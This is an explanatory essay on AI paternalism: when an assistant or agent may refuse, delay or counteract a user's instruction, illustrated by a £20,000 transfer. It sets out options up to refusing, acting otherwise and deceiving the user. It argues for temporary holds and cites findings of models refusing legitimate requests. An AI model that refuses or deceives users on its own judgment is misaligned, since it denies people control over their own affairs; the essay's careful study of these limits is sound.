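# When an AI may override a user for the user's own good

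## What counts as an AI overriding a user for the user's own good

Paternalism is interference with a person, without their consent, for their own good. Most of the familiar cases come from law and medicine, such as a state making motorcyclists wear helmets or a doctor keeping a diagnosis from a patient to spare them distress. Much of the debate still goes back to John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) denied that a person's own good is ever enough to justify using power over them against their will.

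AI systems can now interfere in the same way. An AI assistant gives answers and advice, and an AI agent also takes actions such as sending emails, booking flights and moving money. Either may conclude that its user is making a mistake. Developers already call this danger paternalism. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), which sets out how a language model should behave, calls for a model that is "substantively and non-paternalistically helpful". *Positive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI designed to help people flourish, lists the question of when such a system might acceptably resist its user's stated wishes as an underexplored problem.

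A user might give an AI agent access to their bank account and then tell it to transfer £20,000, most of their savings, to an account they name. The agent has seen enough of the user's affairs to believe that this is a mistake. Before we can judge whether it may do something other than obey, we need to know which of its possible responses would be paternalism.

### Dworkin's three conditions

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when three things hold:

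1. The act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy (autonomy being a person's capacity, and on many views their right, to run their own life by their own judgement).
2. The other has not consented to it.
3. The first party does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

If the agent refuses to send the £20,000 because it believes the user will be worse off, it seems to meet all three conditions, though each is more questionable than it looks.

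Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest and gives two cases to show why. A father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. A wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. The child had no legal claim on the inheritance, and the pills were the wife's, so it is hard to say what liberty the child or the husband lost. A chatbot that declines to recommend a vape is in a similar position, since the user can look elsewhere in seconds. The savings agent interferes more clearly, because the money belongs to the user, who gave the agent access for this sort of errand. Even so, the size of the interference depends on how easily the user can get around it. A user who can make the payment in a banking app in a minute loses little, while one who cannot read a screen and manages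 everything through the agent loses a great deal.

Some philosophers define paternalism by its motive rather than its effect on liberty. Begon's survey *Recent Work on Paternalism* describes these definitions, which treat paternalism as distrusting another person's ability to choose well and assuming that one can choose better. The vape refusal then counts, however little it burdens the user. Engelen (2018), in *Paternalism Revisited*, reviews two books that drop Dworkin's first two conditions, and points out that they need a replacement because the third alone would make all beneficence paternalistic. The motive view has a practical advantage for AI because a chatbot's refusals rarely restrict anyone's liberty by much, so a test of liberty alone would pass nearly all of them, whatever the reason for the refusal. It is therefore useful to define an override slightly more widely, as an AI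 refusing, delaying, altering or counteracting what a user instructed because it believes this serves the user better. Whether the user has another route to the same result affects how serious the override is.

The second condition, the absence of consent, can be met even if the person doesn't object or doesn't know what the AI is doing. This matters for software that people install freely and whose terms they accept unread. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, imagines an app that learns to leave certain foods out of its suggestions. Agreeing to use the app hardly means agreeing to each exclusion, especially those the user never notices. Kühler compares the app to a friend whom the user generally allows to offer advice, but who hides a perfectly good option because they think it would do the user no good. The user could still complain.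 By the same reasoning, a clause in the terms of service about "protecting your financial wellbeing" would probably not count as consent to a blocked transfer.

Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strong, because people tend to interfere for several reasons at once. Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* (1972) gives the example of a motorcycle helmet law, which the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld partly on the ground that injured riders might become a public expense. That reasoning, which Dworkin thought very dubious, justifies the law as protecting taxpayers rather than riders. An AI agent's interference can be similarly ambiguous. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that nudges its user to stand up. If the user's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may well serve the user, but if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's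 requirements, it may be exploitative manipulation. Likewise, an agent that blocks the £20,000 because its developer fears a lawsuit is protecting the developer, even if it words the refusal kindly.

### Refusals that are something else

Many refusals fail the third condition. Sunstein (2013) notes in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* that stopping people from beating others up or stealing their cars is not paternalistic. If the savings are in a joint account and the agent refuses for the other holder's sake, it is protecting a third party. Mixed cases will be common, since other people often rely on the money a user loses.

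An AI may also refuse out of deference to a rule. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, report that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. Such refusals may be bad behavior, but they are not made for the user's good. The same is true when an AI refuses to place a bet simply because gambling is wrong. Dworkin likewise distinguishes paternalism from legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is wrong. The two are close only for someone who thinks, as Plato did, that acting wrongly damages the wrongdoer's soul.

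An AI also doesn't override a user when it is unable to do what the user asks. For example, an agent whose payment tool has a £10,000 limit does not override a user by failing to send £20,000. If the developer set that limit to keep users from making rash transfers, the limit is paternalistic on the developer's part.

Finally, people sometimes ask to be restrained. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens. A user can give an agent a similar order, and an agent that keeps to it is arguably doing as it was told.

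The remaining cases are paternalism, which need not be wrong. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, borrow an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto the downtown one, and the other pulls them off. London and Heidari accept this because the second friend knows what the first would choose if they were paying attention, the first is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is proportionate to the trouble it prevents, whereas stopping the whole train would not be. They even call such conduct a form of assistance, though they expect cases that meet all four requirements to be rare.

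### Soft and hard, weak and strong, pure and impure

Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere with a person's choice for their own good only if the choice is involuntary or uninformed, or to find out whether it is. The usual illustration is Mill's example of a person about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. A soft paternalist agent might hold the £20,000 until it has confirmed that the user knows whose account it is going to, and would then send it. Hard paternalism is the view that even a voluntary and informed choice may sometimes be overridden for the chooser's good. A hard paternalist agent could keep refusing to send the money even after the user had answered every question correctly.

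Weak paternalism corrects only a person's choice of means to their own ends, while strong paternalism also corrects the ends. Dworkin imagines someone about to jump out of a window. A weak paternalist may hold them back if they believe they will float gently to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may do so if they are jumping because they think it important to be spontaneous.

Begon notes that parts of the literature confuse the two distinctions by using "soft" for help with a person's own goals. An example that shows the difference is a driver who knows the accident figures, cares more about safety than convenience, and still doesn't buckle up. Forcing this driver to wear a seat belt is weak paternalism because it serves the driver's own end. It is arguably also hard paternalism because the driver was accurately informed and nobody was pressuring them.

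Whether an intervention concerns a person's means or their ends also depends on how those ends are described. Sunstein observes that if a person's end is for life to go well, every intervention is about means, but if the end is to smoke this cigarette right now, nearly every intervention is about ends. An agent could describe the same blocked transfer as serving the user's wish for a secure old age or as thwarting their wish to send £20,000 tonight. Engelen proposes asking which goals people identify with and which they regard as distractions from their plans. That seems right, but it requires knowing the person rather well.

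Paternalism is pure when the people whose freedom it limits are the same people it protects, as when a town bans swimming at a beach with no lifeguard. It is impure when it also limits other people, as when a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. A company that barred investment firms from pitching to its AI agents, to keep users away from bad investments, would be practising impure paternalism.

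Sunstein uses "soft" in another sense. He ranks interventions from soft to hard by how much they burden the chooser, regardless of how voluntary the choice was. The soft end consists of nudges, which predictably alter choices by changing how options appear, without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Fines and bans are at the hard end. An agent that blocks a payment the user has been tricked into making is therefore soft in the philosophers' sense but hard in Sunstein's. If an agent quietly makes "cancel" the easy option for a user who knows exactly what they are doing, Sunstein would call the intervention soft, while a philosopher would see a minor case of hard paternalism. From here on, "soft" has the philosophers' meaning.

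### From informing to deceiving

An agent that thinks the transfer is a mistake can respond in several ways, listed below roughly from mildest to most intrusive.

| Intervention | What the agent does about the £20,000 |
|---|---|
| Inform | Mentions that the name on the receiving account does not match the payee, and sends the money |
| Warn | Tells the user that it thinks the transfer is a mistake and why, and sends the money |
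| Ask for confirmation | Holds the money until the user repeats the instruction |
| Delay | Holds the money for a day, whatever the user replies |
| Refuse | Does not send the money, and tells the user so |
| Act otherwise | Sends £500 instead, locks the savings away, or alerts a relative |
| Deceive | Tells the user that the bank's systems are down |

An agent that informs or warns a user about a transfer does not override the user, because the money still goes where the user sent it. Dworkin holds that even a warning label on a cigarette packet leaves the smoker's liberty and autonomy untouched. Sunstein is a little less sure. He thinks accurate information about everything a person cares about would not be paternalistic, but a label that singles out one feature of a car steers the buyer slightly, and a letter grade for fuel economy steers a bit more. An agent that lists only the ways the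 transfer could go badly similarly steers the user.

A request for confirmation is a borderline case. It catches slips, such as an extra zero, and the user can dismiss it with a word. Millar (2015), writing about medical devices in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, treats protection against accidents as plainly part of good design and protection against a competent user's deliberate acts as a different matter. Asking "are you sure?" once protects against accidents, but by the fourth time it obstructs a deliberate choice.

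Delay and every step after it count as overriding the user. Up to refusal, the user can see what is happening and can insist, which means telling the agent to go ahead after hearing its objection. Deception comes last because it takes away both of these abilities. Dworkin remarks that coercion makes an option less attractive, whereas a lie can make the option harder to take and hide the difficulty. For example, a user who believes that the bank's systems are down has no reason to argue with the agent.

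Systems can also move up this range quickly. In a scenario on the Oxford Uehiro blog, someone goes to the kitchen for a glass of wine and gets a warning on their smartwatch before drinking any. In one message, the digital assistant advises them to put the wine back and go to bed, and threatens to notify their family and physician if they don't.

### Who is the paternalist?

Dworkin's third condition mentions a belief about someone's good, so Kühler amends the definition, conceding that software may not have beliefs. Because apps have no intentions, Kühler counts goal-directed behaviour instead. Apps also have no idea of the good, but a health app behaves as if it had one, because it works towards a pattern of data that its programmers have defined as healthy. An app can influence what people choose, and if it controls something physical, it can also restrict what they do, for example by stopping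 a drunk driver from starting a car. Kühler concludes that a sufficiently autonomous app is itself the paternalist. A reviewer objected that the real paternalist might be the health insurer that makes patients use the app. Kühler replied that when parents tell an older child to watch over a younger one, the older child is a paternalist even if the parents ultimately are too.

Some of Kühler's reservations apply less now than they did in 2021, when it was hard to imagine an app checking whether a user's decision was autonomous. An app built on a current language model can ask the user who the money is for and what they have been told about it, and can follow up on the answers, which is most of what soft paternalism requires.

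Other writers focus on the people and companies behind the device. Millar argues that engineers who decide how a device behaves are already making moral decisions for its users, and warns them against "accidental paternalism in design". For example, whether a patient with an implanted defibrillator can refuse resuscitation depends on whether the device has an off switch. Millar adds that one can treat such a device as the patient's proxy without taking any view on its inner life. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the user's interests first, and suggests that this duty could bind the companies that design and deploy the agents. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they keep some control after release and can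 monitor how people use the product.

The user faces the same interference, a blocked transfer, on any of these views, but the views differ on where to look for its justification. If the developer wrote a rule against large transfers to new payees, the refusal rests on a general belief formed before this user typed anything, and its justification depends on how the rule works across everyone it affects. If the agent assessed this transfer by itself, the justification depends on how well it understood this user. Which view is right also determines who owes the user an explanation, and perhaps compensation, when the override turns out to be wrong. If only the agent were responsible, the user would have nobody to hold to account. Kühler's analogy suggests a sensible division in which the agent does the overriding and the company answers for it, as parents answer for what they have told the older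 child to do.

### Four versions of the transfer

The instruction and the agent's opinion of it stay the same in each of the following versions. The facts about the user differ.

- The account belongs to a fraudster posing as the user's bank, and the user does not know it. Stopping the payment would be soft and weak paternalism, the least controversial combination.
- The user has barely slept for days, is writing to the agent at all hours, and wants to put the money into a business they thought of last night. This may be mania, or it may be enthusiasm. A soft paternalist could approve of a pause to find out which.
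- Three months ago the user told the agent never to let them move their savings late at night, whatever they might say at the time. It is now one in the morning. A refusal may not be paternalism at all, depending on which of the two instructions counts as the user's will.
- The user is well, has thought about it for weeks, and wants to buy into a friend's restaurant that they know will probably fail. Overriding them would be hard paternalism, and strong as well if what they care about is the friend rather than the return.

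## Is the user mistaken about a fact? Mill's bridge

A user who is about to send £20,000 to a fraudster, believing it is going to their bank, is mistaken about a fact. The classic argument for stepping in at such a moment is Mill's passage about an unsafe bridge in chapter V of *On Liberty*. Writers often omit the second half of the passage, which is stricter than the first and matters more for AI.

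### The two halves of the passage

Mill has just granted that guarding against accidents is a proper job for public authority. He then imagines that a public officer, or anyone else, sees a person trying to cross a bridge. According to *On Liberty*, they may seize the person and turn them back "without any real infringement of his liberty" if three things are true:

- Somebody has established that the bridge is unsafe.
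- There is no time to warn the person.
- The person does not want what is about to happen. Mill takes this for granted, since the person "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill's reason is that liberty consists in doing what one desires. This argument is incomplete, because the person also desires to cross the bridge, and the officer prevents that. Mill seems to rely on the fact that the wish to cross depends on a false belief and would disappear if that belief were corrected, whereas the wish to stay out of the river would remain. Taken alone, this reasoning would let anyone who understood our situation better than we did interfere with us constantly. The other two conditions limit it by requiring that the officer know the bridge is unsafe and have no chance to warn the person.

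When there is "only a danger of mischief" and no certainty of it, Mill argues that only the person can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn them but may not hold them back. A parent whose child is stranded on the far bank might sensibly cross a bridge that has a one in five chance of giving way. An officer could know everything about the bridge without knowing about the child. Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to think properly. Those exceptions depend on the person's state of mind, which needs separate tests.

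Almost everything an AI agent knows about a payee is only probable. Suppose it is 90% sure that the receiving account belongs to a fraudster. Mill's view, taken literally, is that the agent should warn the user and send the money. But the money may arrive in seconds, before the user has read the warning. Mill leaves dangers to the person because only they can weigh the risk against their motive, and they cannot weigh a risk they don't know about. This reasoning supports holding the payment until the warning reaches them. It does not support holding the money of the user who is investing in a friend's restaurant and already knows the risk.

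### Stop, inform, check, release

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin changes the story so that the person approaching the bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold them by force until it was clear whether they knew about the danger. If they did know and meant to kill themselves, the soft paternalist would have to let them go on. The example shows that one can justify holding someone without being sure what they know, because the purpose is to find out.

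An AI could follow the same course in four steps:

1. Stop. Hold the action if it would be hard to undo and a warning would otherwise come too late.
2. Inform. Tell the user which fact they seem to be missing, and what the evidence for it is.
3. Check understanding. Get a reply that shows the user has taken the fact in. They need not agree that it settles the matter.
4. Release. Do what the user then decides, whether that is cancelling or going ahead.

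The officer may hold the walker only until the walker knows that the bridge is rotten, because the walker's ignorance is what justifies the hold. Once they know, they may turn round, and then there is no need to hold them, or they may keep walking, which means the officer was wrong about what they wanted. Holding them any longer requires a different reason, such as delirium, or an argument for hard paternalism.

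Holds can also do harm. An hour's delay is usually trivial compared with the loss of someone's savings, but a buyer whose deposit is due at noon could lose a house. The agent should therefore start explaining the hold as soon as it begins.

This use of Mill follows what Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, calls the orthodox view, on which Mill rejects paternalism towards adults except when they are in no position to decide for themselves. Szerletics doubts that Mill's view was this simple, and also raises a practical problem. Voluntariness comes in degrees, so somebody has to set a threshold. Joel Feinberg, who introduced the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, used a sliding scale on which a larger or likelier harm calls for a more fully voluntary choice. An agent using that scale would need stronger evidence of a voluntary choice from a user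 sending £20,000 than from one sending £20. That seems sensible, but Szerletics points out that the threshold is hard to set objectively. An agent could keep raising it until no answer was good enough. Developers could limit this by deciding in advance what counts as an adequate answer for a payment of a given size.

### When an AI has time to warn

A chatbot almost always has time to warn the user. The user decides when to act on its reply, so the warning can go in the same reply as the answer. If a user asks for a driving route over a mountain pass that closed this morning, the chatbot can mention the closure and give the route. Mill's bridge would not help justify withholding the route for the driver's own good.

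An agent may have less time to warn the user, because it acts, and bank transfers, sent emails and deleted files can be impossible to reverse. If the user is present, the agent can nearly always ask before it acts, which causes only a short delay. The decision is harder when the user is away. Suppose a user has told the agent to pay a builder £20,000 at six in the morning, and at five to six, while the user is asleep, an email arrives with new account details for the builder. The agent cannot ask anyone and could not undo the payment, so it should probably hold the money and leave a message. This justification doesn't apply if the agent created the emergency itself. If it noticed on Monday that the details were odd but said nothing until a deadline on Friday, it had four days to warn the user.

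The user in the savings example is awake and in a hurry. A caller claiming to be from the bank's security team has told them that someone has broken into their account and that they must move £20,000 to a "safe account". The agent checks the name on that account and finds it is a private individual's. It holds the payment, tells the user whose name is on the account, and suggests ringing the number on the back of their bank card. It then asks who the user thinks will receive the money. A user who answers "the bank" hasn't taken in the warning. If they ring the bank, learn that nobody there called them, and cancel, the agent has not overruled their aim, which was always to keep their savings safe.

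The same evidence can have an innocent explanation. If the user were paying a solicitor who trades under one name and banks under another, a single reply might explain the mismatch. If it does, the agent should send the money at once.

### The UK's power to delay payments

Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have had a legal power that works in much the same way. It targets authorised push payment scams, in which victims make the transfer themselves. Losses to these scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to annual figures from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body (Payment Expert, 2026).

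A payment firm must ordinarily deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), it may take longer if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the payment order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, explains the threshold in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The firm needs some objective factual basis beyond speculation, but it need not know that there has been a fraud. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, since even customers with steady habits sometimes do unusual things. This standard is weaker than Mill's, which requires the bridge to be known to be unsafe. It seems acceptable for a hold that ends within days, but would be much too weak for a permanent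 block.

The firm must establish its grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may then hold the payment only while it contacts the payer or others who can help, such as the police, and not beyond the end of the fourth business day. The FCA adds that the firm must pay as soon as it is satisfied that it should, rather than wait out the four days.

The firm must also tell the customer by the end of the next business day that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them. The FCA expects the explanation to include the grounds for suspicion, unless the law forbids this, and thinks firms will probably need a person available to answer questions. The firm covers any interest and charges the delay causes, even if it never makes the payment. It does not have to compensate the customer for a missed investment, so the customer can still lose money because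 of a false alarm.

The rules differ most from the four-step procedure when the bank decides whether to release the payment. They give a customer who has understood the warning no explicit right to have the money sent. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had found nothing more. It replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a firm may refuse a payment. A bank that finishes its inquiries without proving fraud may therefore still be able to refuse the payment under its ordinary terms. An AI agent built on the same pattern would need its own rule for deciding whether to proceed at that point.

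### How many warnings fail, and how many holds are wrong

Nobody seems to have good figures for either. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion on the Treasury's impact assessment, gives an estimate of 2.7 to 16.4 million payments raising a potential fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total. An earlier draft had put the number at 16 to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. Staff clear many alerts within the day, so a long hold would affect far fewer payments. The committee rated the plans for monitoring the policy as weak and wanted more detail on how anyone would track the risk to legitimate payments.

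That worry was justified. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), reports that eight firms had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments. But firms supplied no comparable data on how often they hold payments, how often they are wrong to do so, or how many honest payments they delay. One firm said it concentrated on customers likely to fall for scams, such as elderly people with large balances. Age and wealth may be good reasons to look at a payment more closely, but they are not evidence that the payee is a fraudster. It is unclear how much money the delays have saved. The evaluation found that scam losses on comparable payments fell by £73 million a year, but it studied the rules that make firms reimburse victims, not the power to delay payments.

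The evidence on ignored warnings is thinner still. The Paypers reported a survey, commissioned by a company with a commercial interest in the subject, in which only 33% of UK adults said they read fraud warnings before paying. The PSR (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of reimbursement claims because the customer had taken too little care, which can include disregarding a warning. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), one firm used this ground in more than a quarter of its cases while others never used it, so the 3% figure largely reflects how strict firms are and doesn't show how many victims heed warnings.

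In a paper arguing for the new power, UK Finance describes a firm that cancelled any suspicious payment it could not resolve by the end of the next business day. The firm cancelled payments in 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8% of alerts, and in the other 30% the firm never learned whether they had thought better of it or paid by another route. An agent that counted every abandoned payment as a customer saved from a mistake might therefore be overcounting.

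### When the user does not believe the warning

The same UK Finance paper describes an 82-year-old woman, Mrs M, who wanted to give £475,000 to a man she regarded as a good friend so he could buy a house. Her bank concluded that this was a romance scam and refused. She suggested a joint mortgage, then offered to buy the house herself and let him live in it. The investment bank that had held the money also refused. Police visited her, and with her family's help they finally persuaded her. In another case, a 76-year-old woman was investing in bitcoin through a fraudulent firm. Her bank blocked her account several times, and each time she went to the branch and confirmed that the payments were genuine. Police also came to the branch, but the bank did not think it could lawfully hold her money any longer, and she lost £262,000. UK Finance chose these stories to support its case, and none of them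 involves a legitimate payment that a bank delayed.

Both women knew what the bank's warning said, but they thought it was false. Mill's passage can be used to argue both for and against stopping them. It allows someone to seize the walker when there is no time to warn him, and the women had already been warned. But neither woman wanted to hand her savings to a criminal, just as the walker doesn't want to fall into the river.

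If disbelief counts as ignorance, an AI that is wrong could hold the money forever, because it would treat every denial as proof that the user doesn't understand. If hearing the warning is enough to count as informed, a persuasive enough fraudster can defeat any warning. It is probably most reasonable to extend the hold only for a specific check that could change the user's mind or the AI's, such as ringing the bank, insisting on meeting the supposed friend, or waiting a day for a relative to visit. In a third case from UK Finance, a man still wanted to make an investment after a police officer had concluded that it was a scam. His wife asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be there. After the second visit, the man accepted that the risk was real and thanked the bank. Once there is nothing left to check, a temporary hold is no longer justified. An AI that still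 won't send the money is refusing the request, and the refusal needs a different justification.

Checking a user's understanding also depends on honest answers. The Independent reported that in 42% of the romance fraud cases the FCA reviewed, victims did not give the true reason for a payment when asked. A user who falsely says the money is for a new kitchen will pass most tests. The FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* mentions a victim who made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000. That is about £180 a payment, so most would have looked harmless one at a time. An agent that handles a user's messages as well as their money might spot such a pattern sooner than a bank, but it would have to watch the user more closely than many people would like.

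### Mistakes that mix facts and values

Mrs M held a factual belief, that the man was her friend, and a value judgment, that helping a friend was a good use of her money. An agent can separate the two by asking what she would do if the factual belief were false. It might ask, "If he had lied to you about who he is, would you still want him to have the money?" If she says no, her choice depends on a fact that someone can check, and a hold makes sense while they check it. If she would still give him the money, she and the agent disagree about something other than the facts, and the bridge no longer applies.

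It is harder to say that a user is mistaken about a prediction. Whether an investment firm exists is a matter of fact, but informed people disagree about whether bitcoin will go up. Frontier Economics found that some firms block or restrict all payments for cryptocurrency. That may be reasonable when so many of the payments are fraudulent, but it also affects customers who know exactly what they are buying. The same difficulty arises if the restaurant investor puts the chance of success at 40% and the agent puts it at 20%. The agent can give its figure and its reasons, but it has not established that the bridge is unsafe, and the user may know things about the friend's cooking that the agent does not.

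### Whose standard makes it a mistake?

Besides holding a false belief about the world, a user can be mistaken by the standard of their own deeper values. For example, a 42-year-old man breaks his neck in a riding accident and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. He is competent and understands his prognosis, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. If a doctor delays because the request conflicts with what he has long valued, that is internal paternalism, which judges a mistake by the person's own values. External paternalism judges it by someone else's, as when a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against their wishes because most people think their religion is wrong.

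Internal paternalism is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. Some would even call it soft paternalism, because they think a choice at odds with one's deepest values isn't fully one's own. By the ordinary definition, it is still hard paternalism. Either way, it can be temporary, like holding someone back over a question of fact. The doctors can remind him of what he said and give him time to talk it through. If he has got over the first shock, has discussed it at length and still wants to die, they should accept that this may be what he really values.

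An agent could do something similar with the restaurant investor. If the user has said for years that a secure old age matters to them more than anything, the agent can quote this back before it sends the £20,000. Citing a rule that everyone should keep six months' income in the bank would be external, unless the user accepts the rule. But an agent with a long memory will have thousands of the user's remarks to choose from, and can probably find one that conflicts with almost any decision. It may also pick out the remarks that match its own idea of a sensible life and call them the user's true values. Old remarks are evidence of what a person values, but people change. If the user thinks about the quotation and says they now care more about the friend than the money, their answer is better evidence than anything in the agent's records.

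## Is the user able to decide? Tests of voluntariness and competence

A user can know all the relevant facts and still be in no state to decide. For example, a user who has barely slept for days and wants to put £20,000 into a business they thought of last night may know exactly whose account the money is going to and how many new businesses fail. The agent has no missing fact to supply, so Mill's example of stopping someone who doesn't know a bridge is unsafe doesn't apply. But Mill also made an exception for people who are delirious or too excited to think.

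Voluntariness is the degree to which a choice is free of ignorance, pressure and disturbed states of mind. Competence is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, whether or not the person makes it wisely. Doctors and English lawyers usually call competence "capacity", and the two words mean the same thing here.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) gives the fullest account of voluntariness. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg holds that a choice is not fully voluntary if someone forced it, if it depends on a mistake about a relevant fact, or if the person was too upset or excited to think clearly, reasoned badly, or didn't consider it carefully. Hardly any choice meets this standard. For example, people buy houses in a hurry and get married while infatuated.

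Feinberg therefore asks only that a choice be voluntary enough, and the sliding scale mentioned earlier takes account of both how large the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose two users are equally sleepless and excited. One moves £20,000 into an investment account and could withdraw it next week. The other sends £20,000 to an overseas supplier who gives no refunds. The second choice has to be more voluntary than the first before others must respect it.

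Later regret doesn't show that a choice was involuntary. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. If their choice is voluntary enough now, a soft paternalist has no grounds to stop them. Similarly, an AI might correctly predict that a user will regret a choice in ten years, but it would have learned nothing about whether the user is choosing freely today.

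Feinberg justifies this by claiming that nonvoluntary choices are "the genuine choices of no one at all", so blocking one is like protecting the person from a stranger. Arneson thinks this is an exaggeration, which seems right. Some people are impulsive by nature, and a user who has started four businesses on a whim is acting in character when they start a fifth. Feinberg's list is more useful to an agent as a checklist than as a scale for scoring choices.

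### Four abilities

Doctors need a test they can apply at a bedside. Philosophical theories of autonomy are too abstract for this and would disqualify too many decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Clinicians and lawyers instead built their own test around four abilities. An agent could ask about each of them before sending the £20,000.

| Ability | What it requires | A question for the user |
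|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping the basic facts of the decision | What happens to the money if the business never opens? |
| Appreciation | Believing that those facts apply to oneself | Could that happen to you? |
| Reasoning | Weighing options and their consequences | Why put in £20,000 now rather than £2,000 first? |
| Expressing a choice | Settling on an option and communicating it | Which do you want me to do? |

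Appreciation causes the most difficulty. The encyclopedia describes a confused elderly woman whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat what they had told her, including that she might die, but kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed, so she seemed to understand the warning without believing it. A Christian Scientist who thinks that only prayer heals also rejects what the doctor says, but on religious grounds, and clinicians try not to treat that as a failure of appreciation.

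A sleepless user who says "most businesses fail, but mine can't" sounds a little like the woman with gangrene, but also like many people who start businesses. Some theorists want appreciation to include imagining what each outcome would feel like. Psychologists have found that most of us are very bad at this, so the requirement would classify most of us as incompetent. That would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to identify the few adults who can't decide for themselves.

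### The right to be unwise

The UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, makes much the same test into law. Someone is unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Three principles govern how others may apply the test:

- They must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise.
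- They may not treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help, without success.
- They may not treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise.

An AI is well placed to follow the second principle, since it can explain the same thing five times in different words without losing patience. Under the Act, understanding a simplified explanation is enough, and remembering it for a short time can be too. Helping may also mean waiting for a better time, because competence is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Some patients are too drowsy to decide just after a dose of medication but able to decide before the next one. The sleepless user may be competent to order dinner tonight but not to invest their savings until Thursday, after two nights' rest.

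The third principle guards against the old abuse of inferring that patients were incompetent because they had refused their doctors' advice. The usual remedy is to judge competence by how a person reached a decision and ignore what they decided. A dialysis patient who prefers death to more years of treatment can be competent even though most dialysis patients choose differently.

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert think this goes too far. In their example, a severely depressed woman refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, although it helped her once and nothing else has worked. Her reasoning is consistent given her fear, but Culver and Gert would call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. But an agent that used this standard might well call the restaurant investor incompetent too, since few reasonable people put their savings into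 something they expect to fail.

Jacinta Tan and colleagues give a better reason to doubt the four abilities. They interviewed ten young women with anorexia, who did about as well as healthy people on the standard test of competence. Yet most of the women intended to go on losing weight, and they ranked thinness above family, work and their own lives. Many people feel sure that these women could not decide for themselves, but nobody has explained why without also disqualifying people whose values are merely unusual. Saying that anorexia causes the desire to be thin explains little, because doctors define anorexia partly by that desire.

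Tony Hope and colleagues point out that a patient who says she would rather risk death than put on weight may not have held that preference before her doctor asked her to justify herself. She may have constructed it to give the doctor a logical answer. Similarly, an AI that presses a user for reasons will usually get some, but the user may have come up with them only because the AI asked.

### Should the bar rise with the stakes?

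Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), apply something like Feinberg's variable standard to competence. On their sliding scale, the abilities a patient needs depend on how risky the decision is. A patient needs little ability to choose between two similar antibiotics, but a great deal to refuse a safe treatment that would save their life. They argue that any test of competence can wrongly overrule someone who could have decided or leave the decision to someone who couldn't. The second error becomes worse as the danger grows, so the standard should rise with it.

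On this view, a patient near the threshold may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, though the treatment and the patient are the same. Mark Wicclair objects that risk can't change what competence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failing would mean losing a breakfast or a place at chef school. Wicclair suspects that riskier decisions seem to demand more ability only because they are often more complicated. But some very risky decisions are simple, such as sending all one's savings to a stranger.

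Wicclair's stronger objection is that people who favour paternalism when the risks look great could abuse the standards by setting them "arbitrarily and unattainably high". An assessor could then call any sufficiently dangerous choice incompetent, and the rule that competent choices deserve respect would protect nobody. Brock replies that this would follow only if others' wish to overrule the patient were the sole criterion of incompetence, which it isn't. The assessor still has to find something wrong with how the patient is deciding.

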